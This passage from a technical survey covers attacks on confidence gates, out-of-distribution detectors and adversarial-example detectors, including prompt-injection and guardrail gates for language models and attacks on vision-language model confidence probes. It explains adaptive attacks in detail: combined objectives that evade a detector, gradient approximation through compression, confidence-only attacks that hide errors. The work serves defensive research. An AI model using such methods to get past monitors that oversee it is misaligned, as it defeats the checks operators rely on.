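The figures for the plain note are rough. The 95% intervals on the missed share for individual systems span from 21% to 100%, and this measure was not in the researchers' original analysis plan. The near-total failure under a claim of certainty is much less likely to be due to chance. All the gate results come from one easy sorting task, and the prompts did not tell the models to disregard instructions inside an article. The good ranking also did not always hold on other tasks. With easily confused categories from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, the AUROC of low confidence ranged from 0.44 to 0.75.

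Yao and colleagues cite a study with similar results by Azizi and others, which tested guardrail models that decide whether to block an action. Sending the least confident 5% of traffic for review reduced the share of attacks that got through only from 60.1% to 56.7%. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) covers a related task, judging whether a text contains a prompt injection. On 47,611 examples, every gate tested had to send more than 91.8% of inputs for review to miss no more than 1% of attacks.

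### Changing the confidence and leaving the answer alone

All of these attacks produce both a wrong answer and misleading confidence in it. An attacker can also leave the system's answers unchanged and alter only its confidence in each one, which hides the mistakes the system makes on its own.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes such an attack on image classifiers. Like the panda attack, it takes a single gradient step, but this step lowers the classifier's confidence in its chosen label if the label is right and raises it if the label is wrong. If a step would change the label, the attack halves the step and tries again. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so monitoring it does not reveal the attack.

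A white-box attack was tested on EfficientNetB0, a classifier that was right on 77.67% of a standard set of 50,000 photographs. Before the attack, 7% of accepted readings were wrong, averaged over every possible gate threshold, including one that accepts everything. The attack raised that to 55% with brightness changes of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst possible figure for a classifier of this accuracy is about 56%, reached when every wrong reading has higher confidence than every right one. If an operator had accepted only the most confident fifth of the readings, almost all of them would have been wrong.

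More elaborate confidence scores did little better. Averaging the confidence of ten separately trained networks roughly halved the error rate of a single network of the same design at a budget of 0.0005, but made little difference at 0.005. The error rate among images accepted by SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in output for rejecting inputs, rose from 0.67% to about 8% in one version. The attack's main weakness is that the attacker needs to know which readings are right. This is an obstacle for someone tampering with thousands of strangers' images, but much less of one for someone who supplies their own pictures and knows what they show.

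*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that give written answers to questions about pictures. The researchers attacked four open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. The attacker could read the model's gradients and change the picture by up to 8/255. After each attack, the researchers generated the answer again and discarded the item if a single character had changed, which removed only 41 of 12,000 items.

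They also tested seven ways to get a confidence score from inside a model. The simplest was the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Others used probes, small classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer was right. Another score, tested in two versions, measured how stable the answer was under internal disturbances, and some scores combined several kinds of evidence. The AUROC of a score is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. After it, the median was 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations of model and questions, so a typical score ranked wrong answers above right ones almost every time.

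Seven scores tested on twelve combinations gave 84 results, and 83 fell below chance. The exception was a result of 0.52 for one score on Molmo2-4B with yes-or-no questions, and its uncertainty range included chance.

The unchanged answer is more striking than the fall in the scores, because anyone with access to a network's gradients can move almost any number it computes. Even with the answer fixed, an attacker can still shift the probabilities of all the words the model did not choose. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with a limit on how far the model's full set of word probabilities could move at each step of the answer. For one of the probes, 62% of the original effect remained on average. For Gemma-3-12B it was 83% to 93%, even though answers sampled from the attacked model differed from normal ones no more than normal ones differ among themselves. The limit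 was looser in practice for the other three models, and a much tighter one brought their scores back to around chance or better.

An attacker who doesn't know which answers are right can use the model's confidence as a stand-in. Assuming that confident answers are mostly correct, they push high scores down and low scores up. On the two probes where the researchers could test this fairly, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The damage is smaller than when the attacker knows the right answers, because the attacker has only the information already in the score. For example, perfectly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.80 gives 0.20, not zero.

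To test how this would affect a deployed system, Khanmohammadi and colleagues built a gate from one of the combined scores and set it to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images. They then attacked it with images built to mislead either a different score, the word probabilities (a transferred attack), or the gate's own score (an aimed attack). In both attacks, the attacker knew which answers were right. The table shows the share of accepted answers that were correct on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions, adjusted to each model's natural error rate.

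| Model | No gate | Gate, clean images | Gate, transferred attack | Gate, aimed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 89.5% | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.1% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 87.8% | 96.4% | 72.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.5% | 96.9% | 90.9% | 43.7% |

Over all three sets of questions, the gate did worse than accepting every answer in 8 of the 12 combinations under the transferred attack and in all 12 under the aimed attack. The likelihood ratio can be calculated from these results rather than assumed. For InternVL, the gate was about three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one on clean images, but about eleven times as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one under the aimed attack.

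This is strong evidence about a powerful attacker and weaker evidence about other kinds. The attack needs the model's gradients, so it mainly threatens systems built on openly available models. The attacker has to compute it afresh for each picture, and the altered pictures don't work on other models. At 8/255, a careful viewer can see the changes in a minority of the pictures. Saving the picture again as a medium-quality JPEG, at a step the attacker couldn't interfere with, reduced the range over which the attack could move the scores by between a quarter and two thirds. When the models wrote more than a few words, the probes on two of the four models stayed above chance under attack, at 0.58 to 0.62, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The word-probability score failed on all four.

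### Training a better score

Adversarial training may make confidence scores more useful as evidence, because it can reduce overconfidence as well as errors. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained versions of the same designs. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifiers were consistently less confident in their wrong readings, even on unaltered images. Under projected gradient descent, the kind of attack most of them had been trained against, their confidence scores could still be used to distinguish right readings from wrong ones, whereas the ordinary classifiers tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

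(The paper also gives average calibration errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for the adversarially trained classifiers and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The second figure is hard to believe. Calibration error can't exceed the error rate plus the amount by which average confidence falls short of 100%, and for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier both are small. The comparison of confidence in wrong readings is better evidence.)

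The advantage mostly disappeared when Grabinski and colleagues used an unfamiliar attack called Squares, which makes random changes to the image until the label flips. Confidence then exposed wrong readings about as well in ordinary classifiers as in adversarially trained ones. The researchers suspect that the adversarially trained classifiers had been fitted to the attacks used in their training. Even this was a fairly gentle test, because an attack that stops as soon as the label flips does nothing further to raise confidence in the wrong reading.

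Galil and El-Yaniv tested an adversarially trained classifier against an attack on its confidence scores. When changes to the input were limited to 0.0005, the average error rate among accepted readings was 14%, compared with 29% for the ordinarily trained version. At a limit of 0.005, it was 57%, compared with 55%. They suggest that training on their own attack, or on smaller changes, might work better.

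Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested something close to that suggestion on their probes. They left the model itself alone and trained new probes with two goals: to predict whether an answer was right, and to keep the prediction steady when an attacker altered the picture. A weight, β, set the balance between them:

training loss = error in predicting correctness + β × average of the largest change an attack makes to the prediction

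As β increased, the probes became harder to manipulate but less useful. For Gemma on the yes-or-no questions, the smallest β gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The β that did best under attack raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385, still worse than chance, and lowered the AUROC on clean images to 0.629.

A probe can't change the activations it reads. If an attacker can alter the activations that separate right answers from wrong ones, the only way to make the probe robust is to give those activations less weight, which loses the information they carry. In the extreme case, the score ignores the picture entirely. One such score, computed from the question and answer alone, could not be affected by changes to the picture, but it predicted correctness too weakly to be used as a gate.

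The success criterion, set before the experiments, required a probe to stay above 0.55 under attack and remain informative on clean images. No probe met it in any of the twelve combinations. The closest reached 0.536 under attack and 0.755 on clean images. The experiments did not include retraining the models, which could in principle change the activations and not just how a probe weighs them. A separately trained model that checked the answers held up only until the attacker gained access to it too.

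## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

When a cat-and-dog classifier is given a picture of an airplane, a detector could compare the picture with the training photographs and find that none of them resembles it. Here, "foreign" inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and "familiar" inputs come from the same source as the training data. An OOD score is a number meant to separate the two.

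### Five ways to measure it

The largest softmax value can serve as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, assuming the classifier is less confident on inputs unlike its training data. ODIN, a common refinement, divides the logits by a large constant such as 1,000. It also adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, because confidence tends to rise more for images that resemble the training data.

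The energy score keeps information that softmax throws away:

energy = −ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

An input with lower energy counts as more familiar. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give an energy of −3.2. Adding 10 to all three leaves the softmax confidence at 84% but lowers the energy to −13.2. The score therefore relies on familiar inputs producing larger logits overall. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) point out in *TriScore* that some categories get large logits whatever the input, so they first subtract each category's average logit.

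The next two scores use features, the numbers that a network computes just before its logits. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an input's features, h, to the nearest category average, μ:

distance² = smallest value, over all categories c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ records how much the training features vary in each direction, and its inverse converts distances into units of that variation. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. An input 5 units from the average scores 0.25 if it lies in the first direction and 25 if in the second. The method assumes that each category's features are normally distributed, with the same Σ for every category.

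Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example. It doesn't assume that the training data has any particular shape, only that foreign inputs end up where training examples are sparse. The detector has to store the training examples' features and search them for each input. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, that means keeping 1.28 million sets of features.

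The fifth score is the log-likelihood, ln p(x), from a separate generative model that learns how probable each image is. It should be higher for images that resemble the training data than for images that don't.

Gursoy and Mansard tested three of these scores on four ImageNet classifiers. The foreign images included textures, plants and animals, and objects outside the 1,000 categories. The table gives the AUROC for telling foreign images from familiar ones when neither had been adversarially attacked.

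| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Energy was the best of the three on two classifiers and the worst on the other two, so its assumption about large logits seems to hold only for some network designs.

### Confidence far from the data

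*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large class of neural network classifiers becomes more confident as inputs become less like the training data.

A ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero at each internal unit, so every unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

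Multiplying an input x by a growing number α traces a ray outward from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't re-enter one it has left, so it must eventually stay in a single region. From there on, every logit is a straight-line function of α. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, so the confidence in that category approaches 100%. The only exceptions are rays on which two categories tie for the largest slope, and these are vanishingly rare unless the network has two identical rows of weights.

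Suppose there are two categories, and that beyond α = 4 their logits along some ray are

A: 0.2α + 1  B: 0.7α − 1

B's lead is then 0.5α − 2. Confidence in B is 50% at α = 4, 73% at α = 6, 95% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20. If the training data all lie within α = 6, the classifier's confidence is highest outside the range of that data.

Rescaling the softmax doesn't solve this. With the logits divided by 1,000, as in ODIN, confidence is only 50.2% at α = 20, but it is 50.02% at α = 6. The distant input still scores higher than the training data, so no confidence threshold can reject the distant input without also rejecting the training data. Confidence also climbs back to 99.995% by α = 20,000. The energy score fails on this ray too, because the energy keeps falling as B's logit grows.

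Radial basis function networks assign nearly equal probability to every category when an input is far from all the training examples. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ × distance²), one for each training example. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far away the input must be. With two categories, γ = 1 and weights that differ between the categories by 10 in total, confidence is between 49% and 51% for any input at least 2.5 units from every training example. They knew of no similar result for modern neural networks and called finding one a very important open problem.

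The theorem needs α to grow without limit, which images don't allow because pixel values stop at black and white. Classifiers can still be overconfident within that range. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by increasing amounts until ordinary classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median multiple was 1.5 for handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they clipped the results to valid pixel values, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

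More importantly, the theorem's result depends on the design of the network. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values for each input, keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't approach 100% in the way the theorem describes. It can still be very high. With two categories, a lead of 10 for one logit over the other gives 99.995% confidence.

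For networks without that protection, Rashid and colleagues add an extra category meaning "none of these". Its logit depends on the squares of the features, with positive weights. When the features double in size, the ordinary logits roughly double but the extra one roughly quadruples, so it eventually becomes the largest as the features grow. They prove that this keeps the network from becoming arbitrarily confident in the ordinary categories on distant inputs. The proof doesn't cover foreign inputs whose features are of normal size.

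### Training a network to be unsure

Hein and colleagues took a different approach, which was to train the network to be unsure about noise. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images, and the other half of blurred random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled. Their method adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × average over noise images of [highest log-confidence in any category, for any image within 0.3 of the noise image]

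Because the method searches within 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it is a form of adversarial training. The search was needed to keep confidence low under attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise. Training on noise without the search lowered this to 10%, which is ideal with ten categories, but an attack on the noise images raised it to 98.5%. With the search, average confidence under the same attack was 11.2%. The method did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

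The benefit extended to some real images from other datasets. The AUROC for telling SVHN (photographed house numbers) from CIFAR-10 rose from 0.85 to 0.98, but for CIFAR-100, which contains tiny photographs of other everyday things, it stayed at about 0.85. The training also helped a little with attacks on familiar images, although it had included no such attacks. Before the training, attacked CIFAR-10 images almost always received higher confidence than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.03. Afterwards, confidence separated the two no better than chance.

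### High likelihood does not mean typical

A generative model's estimate of an image's probability density can be misleading as a test of how far the image lies from the training data, although it seems more direct. The point with the highest density can be in a region where samples practically never occur.

A set of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), is a point in 1,000 dimensions. The probability density at that point is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is its distance from the origin, so the density is highest at the origin. Each squared number averages 1, so r² averages 1,000 and a typical sample lies about √1,000, or 31.6, from the origin. Almost all samples lie between 29 and 34 away. They fall this far out, even though the density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at a typical sample, because there is far more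 volume at larger distances. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

A detector that rejected only inputs with low likelihood would accept the origin, since no input has a higher likelihood. Similarly, generative image models trained on CIFAR-10 assign a higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) lists three quite different kinds of model for which researchers have reported this kind of failure.

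Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute it to the gap between where a model's density is highest and where its samples actually fall, which they call the typical set. The natural correction is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low:

typicality score = |ln p(x) − average ln p on familiar data|

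Their own test, based on the same idea, detected the foreign images in several of the hard cases.

Typicality may not fully explain the failure. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure happens particularly when the foreign images are simpler than the training images. According to *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), likelihood closely tracks how well an image compresses, and the training data have surprisingly little effect on how a model ranks different sets of images. If so, likelihood partly measures visual simplicity. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that typicality is hard to apply properly with limited data and imperfect models.

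An input can also easily pass a typicality test without resembling the training data. In the Gaussian example, a point with one coordinate of 31.6 and 999 zeros has the same likelihood as a typical sample, though no real sample would look like that. An attacker who can raise or lower an input's likelihood can pass the test by matching the average likelihood of real samples.

### What familiar data alone can teach

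All of these scores rely on a guess about where foreign inputs will be, because the detector's designer has only familiar ones to learn from. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when such a guess can be justified. It defines detection as learnable if one algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable detector for every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration.

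Detection is not learnable without restrictions. Suppose some images could come from either the familiar or the foreign source. The best detector accepts these images if 10% of them are foreign and rejects them if 90% are. The training data are identical in both cases, so a learning algorithm cannot determine from them which detector is best. Fang and colleagues prove impossibility results for both the error rate at a threshold and AUROC.

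Even if familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, a detector may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose all the training examples lie between 0 and 1 on a line, and a new input arrives at 2. It may be foreign, or it may be a rare familiar input that the training set missed. For detectors built on fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because even a 32×32 colour image has 256³⁰⁷² possible values.

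Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every case, and non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm can keep collecting data until it has enough for the particular case. The table summarizes their results.

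| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and foreign data don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a bounded extent |
| No overlap, and either kind of data has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a bounded extent |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
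| As above, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No, even if their extent is bounded |

The algorithm accepts an input only if no possible arrangement of the data could make it foreign. This is easiest to follow when there is a gap, meaning that foreign inputs always lie more than τ from familiar ones. Anything within τ of a training example must then be familiar, so the algorithm accepts those inputs and rejects the rest. This rule is nearly the same as using the nearest-neighbour score. As the training set grows, the accepted area spreads to cover the familiar data.

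A gap is realistic when foreign images differ in both subject and style, and Fang and colleagues also find detection learnable then. But learning it could take an impractical number of examples. In the worst case, the familiar data could include every image whose 3,072 numbers are all either 0 or 1. Any two of these images differ by the full brightness scale in at least one number, so if distance means the largest single difference and τ is less than 1, the algorithm would need an example of each of the 2³⁰⁷² images. Practical detectors succeed because real photographs are far less varied than that. The theory also treats foreign inputs as random draws from a fixed source, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs that way.

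### Attacks on the score itself

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) explains that attackers can use the gradient methods that work on classifiers against OOD detectors by following the gradient of the OOD score instead of the classification loss. The attack can make an out-of-distribution input look in-distribution, or the reverse.

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested attacks that start from images unlike the training data in *Better the Devil you Know*. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave unaltered images of this kind various labels with an average confidence of 53%. After small changes to the images, it labelled them all "cat" with an average confidence of 100%. Detectors that had caught nearly 85% of the unaltered images missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones. Adversarial training on familiar images protected much less against these attacks, which succeeded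 up to four times as often as attacks that started from familiar images.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked detectors both by making foreign inputs look familiar and by making familiar inputs look foreign. In their example of a self-driving car, an altered mailbox that passes as familiar might be read as a stop sign, while an altered stop sign that looks foreign might be ignored. Their white-box attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six sets of foreign images.

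| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| ODIN | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| ALOE with ODIN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The first three methods fell well below chance, so they usually ranked altered foreign images as more familiar than altered familiar ones. ALOE, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, trains the network on the worst small change to each familiar image, with the correct label. It also trains the network on the worst small change to each image in a large outlier collection, where the target is equal confidence in every category. ALOE works well at this budget of 1/255, but the usual budget of 8/255 allows a much stronger attack. ALOE also requires the outlier collection and retraining from scratch.

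### Newer defences

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 report better results under attack, but their tests differ so much that the headline numbers aren't comparable.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a detection method that needs no retraining. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of the image, computes an existing out-of-distribution score for each and takes the median. If the median is high enough that the image could plausibly be familiar, ROSS raises it when the 25 scores agree closely, on the assumption that scores vary less around familiar images than around unfamiliar ones.

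On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a perturbation budget of 8/255 who made out-of-distribution images look in-distribution cut the AUROC of maximum softmax to 0.04 and of energy to 0.03. The best version of ROSS scored 0.59, which is much higher but not far above chance. The noise level is also a compromise between performance with and without an attack. In the version based on GEN, a score that measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are, light noise gave an AUROC of 0.91 without an attack and 0.19 with one. Heavy noise gave 0.59 and 0.50, and the setting that Stoica and colleagues chose gave 0.85 and 0.54.

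The main attacks targeted the underlying score, not ROSS. An adaptive attack that averaged over the random noise did slightly less damage. This is somewhat reassuring, but the only reported test of it used a five-copy version at 4/255.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) introduces SaGD, which retrains the network on adversarial examples and uses the nearest-neighbour score. The training arranges the features on curved surfaces and favours solutions that hold up under small changes to the network's weights. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, SaGD's AUROC was 0.87 without an attack and between 0.87 and 0.88 under five attacks at 8/255. The AUROC of an earlier defence, ATD, fell from 0.83 to 0.66 under one of these attacks.

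SaGD did slightly better under projected gradient descent than with no attack, but an attack aimed at the detector should never improve its performance. The five attacks are standard methods for making a classifier choose the wrong label, and none of them tries to change the nearest-neighbour distance. The results show that ordinary adversarial examples don't stop SaGD from distinguishing foreign inputs from familiar ones, but not how it would perform against an attack designed to make it fail.

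Gursoy and Mansard's TriScore combines energy with two other signals: how close the features are to a decision boundary, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. It gives the most weight to whichever signal looks most abnormal for a given image. Against ten kinds of attack on ImageNet classifiers, mostly at 4/255, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than 15 other methods on all four networks. Its averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.72, compared with 0.83 overall for ordinary foreign images. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it would also have flagged 71% to 89% of the clean ones. These attacks, too, targeted only the classifier, and Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore does not withstand an attacker who knows about it.

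### How far a small change goes

A detector that flags a slightly altered photograph of a cat as foreign is correct under TriScore's test but wrong under Chen's and SaGD's, which count the photograph as familiar. A detector therefore can't do well on both kinds of test.

Chen and colleagues have experimental evidence for their position. They used a standard attack with a perturbation budget of 1/255 to alter images, then passed them to nine OOD detectors, each set to flag 5% of ordinary images. The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and between 0.1% and 8% of the altered CIFAR-100 images. In most cases, then, the detectors scored an attacked image as about as close to the training data as an ordinary one.

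A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7 units. Two different photographs whose pixel values typically differ by a quarter of the brightness scale are about 14 units apart. The altered image is therefore still much closer to its original than to most other photographs, which suggests why a distance measure would accept it. The algorithm for data with a gap between familiar and foreign inputs would also accept it if the allowed change is smaller than the gap, because by assumption no foreign input lies that close to a familiar one.

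Distances between features are more promising, because a small change in pixels can move the features a long way. But the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance to the closest training examples of any category, and an attacker can choose where the features end up. If the attacker moves the panda's features into the middle of the gibbon cluster, the image will get similar scores to an ordinary photograph of a gibbon.

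## Detectors that read internal activations or test the reading for stability

An attacker can pass a distance test by controlling only the panda image's features in the last layer before the logits. But the image also passes through many earlier layers, where its activations may differ from those of a real gibbon photograph. Some detectors search these activations for traces of an attack. Others change the image slightly and check whether the classifier still gives the same label, on the theory that a label forced by tiny changes should be easy to undo.

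### Traces in the activations

One approach needs only clean images. The operator runs the training images through the classifier, records the activations of a hidden layer and measures how well each new image fits in. Kernel density estimation, for example, compares an image with the training images that share its assigned label, t:

density(x) = average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²) over all training images s with label t

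Here h(x) is the list of activations for image x, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the density shrinks with distance. If the classifier labels an image "gibbon" but the image's activations are far from those of every gibbon image in the training set, the density is close to zero and the detector flags the image.

Training a probe usually requires attacked images as well. The developer leaves the classifier unchanged, attacks each training image and records the activations for both the clean and attacked versions. A small network then learns to tell the two apart, and the developer uses new clean images to set a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a more elaborate probe that reads activations at four depths in the classifier, along with the similarities between them. It can therefore respond to an image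 that produces an unusual relationship between early and late activations.

A probe learns whatever separates its clean training images from its attacked ones. That could be something all attacks have in common or a quirk of one attack, dataset or classifier. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved probes between two closely related classifiers without retraining them, the AUROC under adaptive attack was 0.31 to 0.44, worse than chance.

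### Changing the image and reading it again

Feature squeezing, a well-known stability test, reduces the colour depth or smooths the image, then compares the classifier's outputs before and after. Kalita and Singh use six mild changes: they rotate the image by two degrees, brighten it, raise the contrast, add faint noise, blur it and save it as a JPEG. Their score is

stability = ½ × (share of copies that keep the label) + ½ × (1 − average change in confidence)

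If five of the six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89.

The linear classifier with 1,000 features, described earlier, shows when a stability test can work. It gave an input from category A a logit of −2, and an attacker could add 7 by changing every feature by 0.07. Random changes of 0.07 per feature typically move the logit by only 0.22. If the attacker stops as soon as the label flips, at a logit of 0.1, these random changes restore the correct label about a third of the time, but they practically never flip the label of the original input. If the attacker changes every feature by the full 0.07, the logit reaches 5 and random changes of the same size don't change the label.

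Blurring and compression may still help at that point, because they can remove part of the attacker's change. A filter that removed three quarters of it would bring the logit down to −0.25 and return the label to A. But the attacker can look for a pattern of changes that survives the filter.

### The combined objective

An adaptive attacker adds the detector's score to the quantity that the attack optimizes. Let D(x′) be the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious images, and τ the threshold for an alarm. M is the margin defined earlier, the lead of the wrong category's logit over its nearest rival. The attacker then solves

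maximize M(x′) − λ · max(0, D(x′) − τ), with every pixel within ε of its original value

The penalty is zero when the detector raises no alarm, and λ sets its weight otherwise. If D is differentiable, the attacker can combine its gradient with the classifier's and run projected gradient descent as before.

To see how much a detector limits the attacker, suppose the linear classifier has a detector that is also a weighted sum of the 1,000 features, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The detector's weights have the same sign as the classifier's for 750 features and the opposite sign for the other 250. The original attack raises the logit by 7 and the detector's score by 3.5, so the detector flags the input.

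The adaptive attacker first changes the 250 features whose signs differ, which raises the logit by 1.75 and lowers the detector's score by 1.75. Changing 250 of the remaining features then raises both by 1.75. Together, these changes leave the detector's score where it started but raise the logit from −2 to 1.5, so the classifier chooses B with 82% confidence. With twice the budget, the logit would reach 5, as in the original attack.

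The detector has therefore doubled the change needed for a very confident misreading but has not prevented it. An attacker could not evade a detector whose weights matched the classifier's on every feature, but that detector would also flag genuine members of category B. A colour image has thousands of adjustable numbers, so an attacker who has to keep one score below a threshold usually still has many ways to change the image.

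Some detectors include steps that have no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. Attackers substitute an approximate gradient, for example by computing it as if the compression left the image unchanged. If the detector uses random numbers, attackers average the gradient over many draws.

### Ten detectors and the attacks that beat them

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, and their method set the standard for later work. Their attack looks for the smallest change that works, rather than any change within a fixed limit, so a useful detector should make that smallest change larger. They first attacked while ignoring the detector, then tried to fool the detector as well. The table shows results on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. "Principal components" are the directions in which a set of images varies, ranked from most variation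 to least.

| What the detector relied on | Attack that ignored the detector | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" category in the classifier | Detector caught 98.5% on digits | Always worked, with a 10% larger change |
| A separate network trained on clean and attacked images | Detector was 98% accurate on digits | Always worked, with a change about 10% larger |
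| A probe on an inner layer | Detector caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Worked, with a 34% larger change |
| The lowest-ranked principal components of the pixels | Detector worked on digits but not on CIFAR-10 | Worked |
| Hiding those components from the classifier | Not tested | Needed a smaller change than for an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | First stage caught 62% on digits, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
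| A statistical comparison of whole batches | Detector missed batches of 100 digits and of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | Detector worked on digits but not on CIFAR-10 | Worked on digits, with an 86% larger change |
| Disagreement among randomized copies of the network | Detector caught 75% on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Worked 98% of the time, with a change 80% larger on digits and about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
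| Blurring the image before reading it | Blurring undid 80% of low-confidence attacks on digits | Worked, with no larger change |

Two of the supposed traces depended on the dataset. In unaltered MNIST images, the border pixels are almost always zero. The attacks changed these pixels slightly, and the changes showed up in the lowest-ranked principal components. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and the difference disappeared. Kernel density did even worse on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from.

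Other traces were specific to particular attacks. The inner-layer probe had detected 99% of examples made with simple methods such as the one-step attack. Carlini and Wagner tested it against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the probe. Although they tried many ways of training the probe, it detected a smaller share of these examples and raised false alarms on more than a quarter of clean images.

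The most instructive detector ran the network 30 times, switching off a different random set of units each time (a technique called dropout), and flagged images on which the runs disagreed. The first attack aimed at it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, which could have been reported as a success for the defence if testing had stopped there.

Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own objective. Its disagreement score depended on softmax probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced the score properly against the rest of the objective. They replaced the score with the simpler goal of making many randomized copies all give the same wrong label, and that version worked 98% of the time.

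### Checking whether the attack was strong enough

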